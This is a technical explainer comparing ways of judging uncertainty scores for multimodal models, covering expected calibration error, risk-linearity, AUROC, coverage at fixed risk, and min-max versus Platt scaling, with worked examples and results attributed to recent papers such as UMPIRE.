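# Calibration error and proportionality to error rate as tests of uncertainty scores in multimodal generation

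## Uncertainty scores and error rates in multimodal models

A multimodal model is a generative model that takes in or produces more than one kind of data, such as text, images, audio and video. Its outputs are sometimes fluent but wrong. An uncertainty score is a number that a program computes for one output, without using the right answer, to indicate how likely that output is to be wrong. A higher score means more doubt. Researchers test these scores on questions with known answers by comparing the scores with the error rate, but they disagree about how a good score should relate to that rate.

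*UMPIRE* (Lau, Dao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how an uncertainty score is used. A user shows a model a photograph of a "No Littering" sign and asks about it, and the model answers "Parking". The software around the model must either accept this answer or pass the question to a person. It has no reference answer, but it can compute the score, accept answers that fall below a threshold and escalate those above it. People can review only so many questions, so the software can't escalate everything, and this method is useful only to the extent that the score tracks actual errors.

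### Marking answers and counting errors

To measure that link, researchers run the model on a benchmark with reference answers and mark each output right or wrong. The simplest rule is exact match, which requires the output to be identical to the reference. Lau and colleagues use it for their main results, and they accept a match with any of the listed answers when a benchmark has several. Exact match is easy to compute but strict, so "dropping litter" is marked wrong if the reference is "littering".

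A looser rule measures text overlap. *Semantic Volume* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which studies text-only models, marks an answer wrong when its ROUGE-L score falls below 0.3. ROUGE-L measures how much wording the answer shares with the reference in the same order. A third option is a judge model. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs* (Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model GPT-4o the question, the reference and the answer, and asks for a yes or no on whether the answer matches the reference in meaning. The judge accepts synonyms but makes errors of its own. It also gives one verdict on the whole response, so it may mark a long, mostly correct answer wrong because of one false claim, and the label does not separate an invented fact from an omission or an over-cautious refusal.

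Lau and colleagues repeated one comparison under all three rules, on 3,000 questions from the photograph benchmark VQAv2, and their own score came out ahead each time. This is some evidence that the ranking of scores does not depend on the rule. The error rate, however, goes up whenever the rule gets stricter, so a score that agrees with it under a lenient judge will understate it under exact match.

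An error rate describes a group of outputs, because a single output is either right or wrong. If 200 answers have scores near 0.3 and 60 of them are wrong, the error rate at that score, written r(0.3), is 30%. Few answers share exactly the same score, so researchers group answers with similar scores into bins and calculate the share of errors in each bin. The rate also depends on which questions are included. The twelve models that Seifi and colleagues tested averaged 84.9% accuracy on ScienceQA, a multiple-choice science benchmark, and 45.8% on MMMU, a harder benchmark that spans many disciplines. Their average error rate was therefore about 15% on ScienceQA and about 54% on MMMU.

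### How each score works

Most of the scores below use repeated sampling. The model produces one answer for the user at a low temperature, then k more answers to the same question at a higher temperature. Temperature controls how much randomness enters the choice of each token (a word or piece of a word). The score summarises how much the extra answers disagree, how improbable they are, or both. It therefore describes the spread of the model's answers to a question, while only the low-temperature answer is marked right or wrong.

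Length-normalised entropy uses only probabilities. For each sampled answer, the program divides the negative natural logarithm of the model's probability for the whole answer by the number of tokens, then averages the results over the samples. A two-token answer with probability 0.25 has a value of 0.69 before averaging. Each extra token lowers the probability of an answer, so without the division, long answers would look more uncertain just because they are long.

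Token-based scores treat "do not litter" and "no littering" as different answers, though they mean the same thing. Semantic entropy, described by Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) in *Semantic Uncertainty*, addresses this by sampling several answers, clustering those with the same meaning, and computing the entropy over the clusters. Two answers share a cluster if a separate language model classifies each as implying the other. If seven of ten answers mean "littering" and three mean "parking", using cluster frequencies as probabilities gives an entropy of −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3, or about 0.61. Ten answers with one meaning give 0, and ten with different meanings give the maximum, ln 10, or about 2.30. *Uncertainty-o* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides by that maximum to get a score between 0 and 1, here 0.27. The calculation does not ensure that this score matches the probability of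 error.

EigenScore uses embeddings from the model's internal layers instead of clusters. Each sampled answer has an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. In *INSIDE*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) measure how far the embeddings scatter by averaging the logarithms of the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix, which are the amounts of spread in different directions. Identical answers have no spread, and the logarithm of zero is undefined, so the method adds a tiny constant before taking logarithms. The default constant is 0.001, but Lau and colleagues got better results with 0.00000001. The absolute score means little, because a set of identical answers scores about −6.9 with the first constant and about −18.4 with the second.

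Stated confidence needs no access to the model's internals. The prompt asks for an answer and a confidence between 0 and 100, and the program subtracts the confidence from 100 to get an uncertainty score. Seifi and colleagues found that 80.7% of the replies their program could read gave the maximum confidence, whether the answer was right or wrong, so most answers tie at an uncertainty score of 0. They also found that 9.6% of responses did not follow the requested format. A related method, P(true), shows the model its own answer with the options "True" and "False", and reads the probability of "True" from the output distribution. This avoids the clustering at round numbers but requires access to the model's probabilities.

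UMPIRE, the score that Lau and colleagues propose, combines the scatter of the embeddings with the probabilities of the answers:

V = U + αQ

U = (1/2k) log det(ΦΦᵀ + εI)

Q = (1/k) Σ (1 − pᵢ)

Here Φ is a matrix in which each row is the embedding of one of the k sampled answers, scaled to length 1. The tiny constant ε keeps the logarithm finite, I is the identity matrix, and pᵢ is the probability the model assigns to the i-th answer given the question and the photograph.

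The determinant in U is a squared volume. Li and colleagues, whose own score uses the same construction, illustrate this in three dimensions, where three embeddings span a slanted box. The box is almost flat if the embeddings point in nearly the same direction, and its volume is larger if they point in very different directions. For two answers, ignoring ε, U equals a quarter of ln(1 − c²), where c is the cosine of the angle between the embeddings. U is −0.42 for two similar answers (c = 0.9) and −0.003 for two unrelated ones (c = 0.1). Since every embedding has length 1, U cannot exceed zero except by a tiny amount due to ε.

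Q estimates the chance that two answers drawn independently from the model would differ. The true value is 1 − (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.18 for a model that puts 0.9 of its probability on one answer and 0.1 on another, and 0.8 for a model that spreads its probability evenly over five answers. The weight α puts the two terms on a similar scale. Lau and colleagues set it from the ratio of the medians of U and Q on a batch of unlabelled questions from the task, so the scale of V can change from one task to the next. The sum comes from multiplying each embedding by exp(α(1 − pᵢ)), which stretches improbable answers more, and taking the logarithm of the resulting volume. The stretching factors separate from the determinant and become αQ.

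Both terms are useful because either can be high when the other is low. In the case of the sign, "Parking" had a high probability, so Q was low, but the sampled answers included "Traffic", "Dump" and "Truck", whose embeddings lie far apart, so U was high. In a second case, the model wrongly answered "10" to a counting question. The embeddings of the samples "6", "7" and "8" lie close together, so U was low, but the probability was spread thinly over many digits, so Q was high. These two examples are hand-picked, and better evidence comes from a statistical test on five sets of image questions, in which adding U to Q improved the prediction of errors on every set.

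Sampling takes time, which matters when a system has to decide while the user waits. On a single GPU, UMPIRE took about one second per question with five samples and over eight seconds with fifty, the number used in the main experiments. Using fifty samples instead of five only slightly improved how well it separated right answers from wrong ones.

The scores come out in different units. Lau and colleagues averaged four of them over clean images:

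| Score | Possible values | Average on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised entropy | zero upwards | 0.078 |
| Semantic entropy | zero upwards; at most ln k when computed from cluster counts | 0.329 |
| EigenScore | negative or positive | −7.608 |
| UMPIRE | negative or positive | 0.886 |
| Stated confidence, subtracted from 100 | 0 to 100 | not in this comparison |

A value of −7.6 can't be read as a probability of error. Percentage changes in UMPIRE scores can also mislead, because the logarithm of a volume has no natural zero and "twice as uncertain" has no fixed meaning on such a scale. When the researchers added noise to the images, the average UMPIRE score went from 0.886 to 5.298, which they report as a rise of 497.6%. Adding 10 to every score would not change which answers look more doubtful, but it would reduce that rise to 41%.

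### Errors that repeat

Scores that depend on sampling detect answers that vary between samples but miss errors that the model repeats with confidence. If all fifty samples had been "Parking", each with a probability near 1, semantic entropy would be zero, EigenScore would be at its minimum, and both U and Q would be low, so the system would accept the answer.

Lau and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They target confabulations, which are arbitrary wrong answers a model gives when it lacks the relevant knowledge, and they exclude consistent errors, such as those that flawed training data can cause. Li and colleagues also put confident hallucinations outside their scope. The exclusion is reasonable for a method that has no access to the right answer, but a deployed system makes both kinds of error. If 8 of every 100 unanimous answers are wrong, the error rate at the lowest possible score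 is 8%, and no threshold can lower it.

Short answers make this worse. In Seifi and colleagues' tests, ten sampled answers to a ScienceQA question fell into 1.4 clusters of meaning on average, so semantic entropy was often zero for both right and wrong answers. If a user tolerates 20% errors among accepted answers, a perfect ranking would have let the models answer 78% of the short questions, while the best score let them answer 51%. Seifi and colleagues attribute the shortfall to confidently wrong answers. These probably explain much of it, but right answers with high uncertainty scores must also contribute.

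Varying the input might reveal repeated errors. Zhang and colleagues rephrase the question or rotate and blur the image, then look for changes in the answer. This may well expose errors that depend on one wording, but it may not expose errors that the model learned from bad data. Seifi and colleagues found that input changes of this kind did not consistently improve on plain sampling. Drawing more samples did not consistently help either.

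### Three demands on a score

An uncertainty score is risk-linear if the error rate rises in a nearly straight line with the score. The usual measure of risk-linearity is the calibration Pearson correlation (CPC), which is the correlation across bins between each bin's score and its error rate. A CPC of 1 means that the bins lie exactly on a rising straight line. A score is calibrated if, read as a probability, it equals the error rate, and the expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the two. Discrimination requires only that wrong outputs score higher than right ones. AUROC measures this as the chance that a randomly drawn wrong output scores above a randomly drawn right one.

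Many authors apply more than one of these tests, so the disagreement is over which matters most. Lau and colleagues use all three and treat the straight line as a useful property in its own right. Zhang and colleagues report both AUROC and ECE. *FUSE*, which combines uncertainty about the input and uncertainty in the model's answers into one score, emphasizes calibration most in its claims. Seifi and colleagues also compute calibration error, but they conclude that better ranking, rather than better calibration, would make these models safer to deploy, because recalibrating the scores did not solve the problem of confidently wrong answers.

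## The view that the score should equal the probability of error

Calibration, the condition that r(s) = s, is stricter than risk-linearity, which allows any rising line b0 + b1s, because it requires b0 = 0 and b1 = 1. It also requires a score between 0 and 1, so most raw scores must be converted first.

### Computing the expected calibration error

ECE weights each bin's gap between score and error rate by the bin's share of the outputs, then adds up the results:

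ECE = Σⱼ (nⱼ/N) |pⱼ − rⱼ|

Here nⱼ is the number of outputs in bin j, N is the total number of outputs, pⱼ is the bin's score and rⱼ is its error rate. Many papers write the formula with confidence and accuracy instead. The result is the same if confidence is 1 minus the uncertainty score, because accuracy is 1 minus the error rate.

Papers differ in how they form the bins. *Calibrating Uncertainty Quantification of Multi-Modal LLMs using Grounding* (Padhi, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal-width intervals and uses the average confidence in each. Lau and colleagues put equal numbers of answers into 50 bins and use the highest score in each. Small differences in ECE between papers therefore mean little.

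Take five bins of equal size with raw scores from 1 to 5. Min-max scaling subtracts the lowest score and divides by the range, here 4, so that the scores run from 0 to 1:

| Raw score | Scaled score | Error rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The gaps add up to 1.10, so the ECE is 1.10/5 = 0.22. The correlation between score and error rate is 0.99, so the score is almost perfectly risk-linear, but it is still badly calibrated. A user who read the top score as a probability would expect every answer in that bin to be wrong, but 40% are right.

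ECE does not measure the direction of the gaps. In this example the scores are too high in four bins out of five, so they exaggerate the risk. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) adds a measure of overconfidence, which is average confidence minus accuracy. Here average confidence is 50% and accuracy is 70%, a difference of −20 points, which indicates underconfidence. ECE is always at least the size of this difference, because gaps in opposite directions cancel in the difference but not in ECE. Comparing the two numbers shows how much of the miscalibration is in one direction.

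### Costs, totals and comparisons

The best argument for calibration is that a probability can be weighed against the cost of a mistake. Suppose a wrong answer costs a company $20 and a human review costs $2. Accepting an answer with error probability p costs $20p on average, so a review is worthwhile when p is above 10%. If a mistake costs $200, the threshold drops to 1%, and the software can apply it immediately. A semantic entropy of 0.61 can't be compared with either threshold. A risk-linear score can't either, because the user knows that equal steps in the score add equal amounts of risk, but not how large those amounts are or what the risk is at the lowest score.

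Calibrated scores can also be added up to estimate the number of errors. If a system accepts 1,000 answers with an average score of 0.04, its operator can expect about 40 errors. This estimate helps the operator decide whether to deploy the system, and a ranking of the answers does not provide it.

Probabilities can also be compared across models and tasks. Lau and colleagues point out that entropy values are hard to compare when the number of possible answers differs. A model split evenly between "yes" and "no" has an entropy of 0.69. A model that gives 83% to one of five options and divides the rest equally has the same entropy. If both models' probabilities are accurate, the first will be wrong half the time and the second 17% of the time. A calibrated score would be 0.50 for the first and 0.17 for the second, and a system choosing between the two answers could use these scores to pick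 the second.

These uses require a number that means the same thing everywhere, so the case for calibration depends on how well methods can produce such a number and keep it accurate.

### From image classifiers to multimodal models

*Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) traces ECE to a 2015 paper by Naeini and colleagues. ECE became prominent after Guo, Pleiss and colleagues reported in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that modern networks were poorly calibrated, unlike those of a decade earlier, and that calibration got worse even as classification errors fell. A survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), still describes ECE as the most common calibration measure in deep learning. But Kuan, Huang and Lee, in *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026), used AUROC and a measure of accuracy after rejection for their main tests of uncertainty scores in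 audio models.

An early study of multimodal models found errors in both directions. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Uncertainty*, gave models multiple-choice questions and used the probabilities of the options as confidence. On MMBench, a set of image questions, three models had almost the same accuracy:

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B, fine-tuned | 0.741 | 0.757 | 0.075 |
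| LLaVA-13B, fine-tuned | 0.741 | 0.836 | 0.101 |
| Qwen-VL | 0.742 | 0.604 | 0.137 |

LLaVA-13B was overconfident and Qwen-VL was underconfident, and in both cases the difference between average confidence and accuracy accounts for nearly all of the ECE. LLaVA-7B's average confidence was almost right, but its ECE was 0.075, so it must have been overconfident in some bins and underconfident in others. Subtracting a constant from the confidence would reduce LLaVA-13B's ECE but would not reduce LLaVA-7B's much.

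Padhi and colleagues tried to lower the confidence given to repeated errors. They checked 75 medical questions by hand and found that the model gave consistently incorrect answers on 25 of them. Their method brings in a second model that estimates how well the answer matches the image. If c is the original confidence and g is the second model's confidence, the new value is:

c × g^(1/T) + C

The constants T and C come from a labelled validation set. For LLaVA on VQAv2, four scores based on repeated sampling had ECEs between 0.108 and 0.445 before adjustment, and between 0.029 and 0.125 after adjustment with the best checking model for each score. On the medical benchmark Slake, the ECE of semantic entropy fell from 0.376 to 0.008.

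Those are large improvements, and a check against the image adds information that repeated sampling lacks. But the formula can also produce a low ECE without distinguishing one answer from another. If T is very small, g^(1/T) approaches zero for any g below 1, and every answer gets a confidence close to C. If C is also close to the model's accuracy, the ECE will be near zero. An ECE of 0.008 alone can't show how much of the improvement came from the image check.

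Audio models give a cleaner example because the same experiment also measured what users could do with the scores. In *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference*, Chen (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni 3B on multiple-choice questions about marine mammal calls, the timing of sounds and complex everyday recordings. One version used AdamW, a standard training method that finds a single value for each trained weight. The other used IVON, which learns a mean and a variance for each one. At test time, the IVON version averaged the predictions from eight sets of weights drawn from this distribution.

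Accuracy hardly changed, from 80.1% to 80.4% on average over the three domains, but ECE fell from 0.162 to 0.100. The share of questions that the model could answer while keeping errors below 5% rose from 46.8% to 59.0%. Here, better calibration came with better selection of answers, but the two did not always improve together. On the marine mammal questions, averaging eight sets of weights gave a lower ECE than using the mean weights alone (0.066 against 0.074), but the share answered at the 5% limit was slightly smaller (85.4% against 85.8%).

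### Min-max scaling

The confidences in the audio study were already probabilities, but scores such as UMPIRE and EigenScore must be converted. Min-max scaling is attractive because it requires no labels. Lau and colleagues take the lowest and highest scores from an unlabelled 5% of each benchmark and use them to scale the rest.

The method assumes more than it appears to. Let a and b be the lowest and highest scores in the sample, and let p be the scaled score:

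p = (s − a)/(b − a), so s = a + (b − a)p

If the raw score is risk-linear, the error rate at p is:

b0 + b1[a + (b − a)p] = r(a) + [r(b) − r(a)]p

When a score s is rescaled to p = (s − a)/(b − a), where a and b are the lowest and highest scores in the sample, the error rate r equals p everywhere only if it rises linearly with s, from 0 at a to 1 at b. The sample must therefore include answers at the bottom of the range that are almost never wrong and answers at the top that are almost always wrong.

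In practice, r(a) can be above 0 because a model confidently repeats some errors, and r(b) can be below 1 because a model may guess correctly on some questions even when its samples disagree. If r(a) is 0 and r(b) is 0.6, the gap at p is 0.4p, and the ECE is 0.20 when the scaled scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. This is close to the 0.22 in the worked example, so nearly all the miscalibration there comes from r(b) being below 1.

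Outliers cause a further problem, which Lau and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the unlabelled sample in the example also contains one answer with a score of 9. The five bins now scale to 0, 0.125, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.5, and their ECE falls from 0.22 to 0.05. If the outlier is 21 instead, the ECE is 0.20, and the scaled scores understate the risk. The raw scores and error rates of the five bins are the same in all three cases. A low ECE after min-max scaling may therefore depend partly on chance, particularly if the sample is small. 5% of VQA-RAD, a set of 450 questions about radiology images, is only about 22 questions.

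Scaling each task separately also weakens the argument about comparing scores across tasks. The least uncertain answer gets 0 and the most uncertain gets 1 on every benchmark, whatever its error rate. The scores look like probabilities, but the same score may correspond to different error rates on different tasks.

### Platt scaling

Platt scaling uses labelled answers to fit an S-shaped curve:

p = 1/(1 + exp(−(As + B)))

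The program chooses A and B to make the observed right and wrong answers as probable as possible. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, use Platt scaling to convert an entropy score for a text-only model, because such scores rank answers well but have no probability scale. If A is positive, the conversion keeps the answers in the same order, so AUROC does not change. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues describe as a one-parameter variant of Platt scaling, divides a model's raw output values by a constant before converting them to probabilities.

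On the five bins, the best fit has A ≈ 0.75 and B ≈ −3.3. It gives probabilities of 0.07, 0.14, 0.26, 0.42 and 0.61, and reduces the ECE from 0.22 to 0.02. Fitting the curve does not require a bin with no errors or a bin with only errors, because the labels show the lowest and highest error rates in the data.

Platt scaling assumes that the logarithm of the odds of an error, ln(p/(1 − p)), rises in a straight line with the score. This conflicts with risk-linearity, in which the error rate itself rises in a straight line. The two can be hard to tell apart over a limited range, as the five bins show, but they differ over the full range. If a score is already perfectly calibrated and spread evenly from 0 to 1, fitting a Platt curve to it raises the ECE from zero to about 0.03. The fitted curve gives an error probability of about 7% at a score of 0 and 93% at a score of 1.

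Lau and colleagues compared both methods on five sets of image questions. For Platt scaling they labelled a random 20% of each set, tested on the other 80%, and averaged over ten random splits. Their comparison includes Neighborhood Consistency, a score that checks whether a model's answers stay consistent when a smaller model rephrases the question:

| Score | ECE, min-max | ECE, Platt | AUROC |
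|---|---|---|---|
| UMPIRE | 0.070 | 0.029 | 0.804 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.194 | 0.036 | 0.773 |
| Neighborhood Consistency | 0.282 | 0.043 | 0.672 |
| EigenScore | 0.222 | 0.049 | 0.792 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.090 | 0.052 | 0.677 |

UMPIRE has the lowest average ECE under both methods. After Platt scaling, its lead is small, at 0.029 against 0.036 for semantic entropy, the next-best method. Most of the differences in the min-max column disappear once labels are available, so these differences reflect the shape and endpoints of each score more than the information it contains. EigenScore separates right and wrong answers nearly as well as UMPIRE, but its min-max ECE is three times as high.

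This improvement requires labelled answers, and a 20% split means 3,000 of them for VQAv2 and 90 for VQA-RAD. After Platt scaling, UMPIRE's ECE was 0.008 on VQAv2 and 0.060 on VQA-RAD. Having fewer labels may explain part of that difference, but the radiology questions are also a different task, and ECE tends to be overestimated on small test sets.

On this evidence, Platt scaling is the better choice for an operator who can label a few hundred answers. Min-max scaling is a fallback when there are no labels, and the operator can't tell from its output whether it has worked.

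### Changing the scoring model or the images

The embeddings and probabilities that UMPIRE needs are often unavailable for commercial models. Lau and colleagues suggest passing the commercial model's answers to a smaller open model and computing the score from that model's internals. They measured the effect of this substitution on LLaVA-1.5-13B, whose internals they could see, by scoring its answers to 3,000 VQAv2 questions with six substitute models.

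| Model that computes the score | AUROC | ECE, min-max | ECE, Platt |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B (the target) | 0.876 | 0.026 | 0.015 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.875 | 0.028 | 0.022 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.863 | 0.112 | 0.030 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 0.843 | 0.130 | 0.033 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 0.845 | 0.156 | 0.050 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-13B | 0.840 | 0.171 | 0.052 |
| BakLLaVA-v1 | 0.840 | 0.206 | 0.040 |

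A smaller model of the same family worked almost as well as the target. The other five models discriminated almost as well, but their min-max ECE was at least four times as high. Platt scaling removed most of this calibration error.

The cause is Q, the probability term in UMPIRE. With a substitute, Q estimates the chance that an answer from the target differs from one from the substitute, instead of the chance that two of the target's answers differ. Suppose the target gives 0.9 to "littering" and 0.1 to "no littering", and the substitute gives 0.1 and 0.9. Each model on its own has a Q of 0.18, but the mixed calculation gives 1 − (0.09 + 0.09) = 0.82. The target's uncertainty has not changed, and the value is high only because the two models prefer different wording.

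The volume term U depends on embeddings and was much more stable. Its min-max ECE when used alone stayed between 0.039 and 0.044 for all six substitutes. For the five poorly matched models, U alone would have been better calibrated than the full UMPIRE score, and its AUROC was at least 0.859. Lau and colleagues recommend substitutes mainly for discrimination. When labels are unavailable, dropping Q may be a reasonable alternative, though this evidence covers only one target and one benchmark.

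A change in the images can also make the scaled scores inaccurate. Lau and colleagues added noise to images, which raised UMPIRE's average score by about 4.4. Suppose an operator had fitted min-max scaling on clean images whose scores covered a range of 10. The average scaled score would rise by 0.44, so it would stay accurate only if the error rate also rose by 44 percentage points. With a range of 5, the error rate would have to rise by 88 points. Scores above the clean maximum would scale to more than 1, and the software would have to cap them at 1.

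A Platt curve has the same weakness. If A is 0.5, an increase of 4.4 in the score multiplies the odds of an error by about 9, which raises a predicted probability of 20% to 69%. The predicted probability should rise somewhat, since noise makes the questions harder, but fitting the curve on clean images doesn't ensure that it rises by the right amount.

A score that barely changes can also give the wrong error rate. EigenScore's average went from −7.608 to −7.523 under the same noise, so a scale fitted on clean images would predict almost the same error rate for noisy ones. If the model made many more mistakes on the noisy images, the scaled score would reflect little of the increase.

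Earlier work on classifiers found a similar problem. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large 2019 comparison in which both accuracy and calibration got worse when the data shifted. Refitting the min-max scale on noisy images needs no labels, but the refitted scale would again give 0 to the least doubtful answer, even if the noise had made that answer unreliable. The operator would need new labels to check whether it had.

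### A constant score with an ECE of zero

The main objection to ECE is that a useless score can get a perfect result. If a model is wrong on 30% of questions and the program gives every answer a score of 0.30, all the answers fall into one bin with an error rate of 0.30. The ECE is zero, but the score doesn't help a reviewer choose which answers to check, and its AUROC is 0.5. Lau and colleagues give the same example with an error rate of 50%.

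In the paper's own results on OKVQA, another set of image questions, Neighborhood Consistency had an AUROC of 0.528, barely above guessing. Yet after Platt scaling its ECE was 0.017, the lowest of the five scores. UMPIRE's ECE was 0.019, although its AUROC was 0.750. This is expected, because when a score has little connection with errors, the best value of A is close to zero and the curve becomes almost flat at the overall error rate. A low ECE after Platt scaling is therefore poor evidence that a score is useful.

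A constant score can also hide differences between tasks. Seifi and colleagues' models had error rates of about 15% on ScienceQA and 54% on MMMU. On an equal mixture of questions from the two benchmarks, a constant score of 0.345 would have an ECE of zero, but it would be off by almost 20 percentage points on each benchmark. Anyone who wants to compare risks across tasks should therefore compute ECE separately for each task.

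Defenders of calibration can reply that nobody should use ECE alone. One remedy is to report it next to AUROC, as Lau and colleagues do. Another is to use a proper scoring rule, which is a measure whose expected value is best when the stated probability is the true one. The Brier score is a common example. It is the average of (p − y)², where y is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and lower is better. If all the answers in a bin have the score p and a share r of them is wrong, the bin's Brier score is:

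r(1 − p)² + (1 − r)p² = (p − r)² + r(1 − r)

The term (p − r)² is the calibration error, and it disappears when p = r. The remainder, r(1 − r), is small when a bin contains almost only right or almost only wrong answers, so it rewards a score that separates them. Applied to the five bins, the measures give:

| Version of the score | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max scaling | 0.22 | 0.240 | 0.76 |
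| Platt scaling | 0.02 | 0.174 | 0.76 |
| Constant 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.210 | 0.50 |

ECE ranks the constant first, while the Brier score correctly ranks the Platt version above it. But the Brier score also places the constant above the min-max version, which ranks answers far better. That ordering is fair if the user intends to read the uncertainty scores as probabilities, but misleading if the user only needs to choose which answers to review. A single Brier score does not show whether the problem is poor calibration or poor separation. It also depends on how hard the questions are, since a constant equal to the overall error rate scores 0.21 when 30% of answers are wrong and 0.05 when 5% are. The Brier score therefore works better alongside ECE and AUROC than as a replacement for both.

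Training a model on a proper scoring rule does not ensure calibration either. Jenane and colleagues trained a text-only model on general knowledge questions to state the probability that its answer was wrong. One version received a reward based on the Brier score, and another received a reward for matching Platt-scaled entropy scores. On GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems outside the training data, the two versions ranked answers about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.669 and 0.667, but the ECE was 0.333 for the version trained on the Brier score and 0.032 for the other. The experiment used a single base model and one outside benchmark, so the advantage of the entropy-based reward may not hold elsewhere.

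## The view that only the order of the scores matters

If only order matters, wrong outputs should get higher uncertainty scores than right ones, but the scale of the scores and the shape of their relationship to the error rate are irrelevant. Jenane and colleagues' two versions of a model ranked answers about equally well, so both versions would count as equally good, even though one had ten times the ECE of the other.

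### AUROC as a count of pairs

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. An uncertainty score ranks the answers from least to most doubtful and puts the four wrong ones in places 4, 7, 9 and 10. Pairing every wrong answer with every right one makes 24 pairs, and AUROC is the share of pairs in which the wrong answer is rated more doubtful. The wrong answer in place 4 is rated more doubtful than three right answers, the one in place 7 more than five, and the last two more than all six. That makes 20 of the 24 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A tie counts as half a pair, so a score that is the same for every answer gets 0.5 however accurate the model is.

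AUROC gives the same weight to every pair of a correct and an incorrect answer. A system that answers only its safest questions depends mostly on how the lowest uncertainty scores are ordered, so researchers also use measures based on the decision to answer or decline.

### Coverage and rejection

Coverage is the share of questions that a system answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. In *Reliable Visual Question Answering*, Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022) applied both measures to questions about images and reported the largest coverage that keeps risk within a limit. In the example, the six least doubtful answers include one error, a risk of 17%. Accepting a seventh raises the risk to 29%, with two errors, and accepting more never brings it back down to 20%. Coverage at 20% risk is therefore 60%.

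The model's accuracy limits this number. If a model answers a fraction a of questions correctly, a perfect ranking reaches a coverage of a/(1 − r) at risk r. With 60 right answers out of 100 and a risk limit of 20%, the system can accept all 60 and 15 wrong ones, because 15 errors in 75 answers is 20%.

Strict limits are much harder to meet. Whitehead and colleagues' best models were over 70% accurate, but they could answer less than 7.5% of questions at 1% risk when they used their own top probability to decide when to answer. A separately trained component that predicted whether each answer was correct raised one model's coverage from 6.8% to 15.6%.

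The area under the rejection-accuracy curve (AURAC) covers all possible limits. The program rejects the most doubtful answers first, records the accuracy of the rest at each step, and averages the results. For the ten answers, accuracy starts at 0.60 with nothing rejected and reaches 1.00 when three remain. The average is 0.81, compared with 0.89 for a perfect ranking and about 0.60 for a random one.

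AURAC depends heavily on the model's accuracy. Lau and colleagues report that UMPIRE had an AURAC of 0.967 on VQAv2 and 0.207 on a video benchmark, although UMPIRE's AUROC was above 0.8 on both. AURAC is therefore useful for comparing scores on the same model and questions, but a high AURAC alone is little evidence of a score's quality.

### Why order may be enough

Suppose a company produces 1,000 answers a day and has staff to check 100. The software sorts the answers by score and sends the 100 most doubtful to the staff. It would send the same 100 if every score were doubled or put through any other increasing function, so it does not matter that EigenScore is negative or that stated confidence runs to 100. If answers arrive one at a time, the software can set its threshold, without labels, at the score that a tenth of recent answers exceeded.

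An operator with labelled answers can also turn scores into probabilities later by fitting a Platt curve or another rising function. This cannot fix a poor ordering, because a rising function keeps the scores in the same order and so separates right from wrong answers no better than the original score does. A researcher designing a score therefore has to get the order right, but can leave the magnitudes to be fitted later.

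Seifi and colleagues provide some evidence for this view. For each model and method, they fitted a rising step function from score to error probability. The methods' ECEs then lay between 0.11 and 0.13, no better than giving every answer the overall error rate as its score. But the Brier score ranked the methods much as AUROC did, so once the scores were on the same scale, the remaining differences came mainly from order. An ECE above 0.10 also means that fitting error probabilities to the scores afterwards worked only moderately well. Each function covered several benchmarks, and the same score may correspond to a different risk of error on each.

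The argument also requires the rescaling to act on the final score. Whitehead and colleagues left temperature scaling out of their tests because they said it does not change the order of the confidences. That is true with two possible answers but not always with more. Suppose a model gives two answers to one question a probability of 0.5 each, and on another question gives one answer 0.45 and eleven others 0.05 each. The first question has the higher top probability. A temperature of 0.5 squares all the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. The first top probability stays at 0.5 and the second rises to 0.88, so the order reverses.

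### Two comparisons from September 2026

Seifi and colleagues tested training-free uncertainty scores on twelve open-weight InternVL and QwenVL models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They used five benchmarks and asked the questions from one of them once for short answers and once for long ones, which made six sets. The table gives averages over models and sets.

| Score | Runs of the model per question | AUROC | Coverage at 20% risk | Correct decisions with one fixed threshold |
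|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel language entropy | 11 | 0.74 | 46% | 70.2% |
| P(true) | 2 | 0.71 | 45% | 66.6% |
| Semantic entropy | 11 | 0.71 | 41% | 67.0% |
| Highest token entropy | 2 | 0.67 | 36% | 64.9% |
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.60 | 28% | 66.1% |
| Answering "unknown" | 1 | 0.60 | 17% | 66.3% |

Kernel language entropy uses the same samples as semantic entropy but replaces the clusters with links between answers, which are stronger when both answers imply each other than when only one implies the other. Highest token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability at each token and takes the largest value, here from an extra run at temperature 1.

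The best method depended on answer length. Highest token entropy almost matched kernel language entropy on short answers (0.75 against 0.76) but fell to 0.57 on long ones, where a single uncertain token is weak evidence about the whole answer. P(true) improved with model size, from an average AUROC of 0.66 at 2 billion parameters to 0.75 at 26 billion and above.

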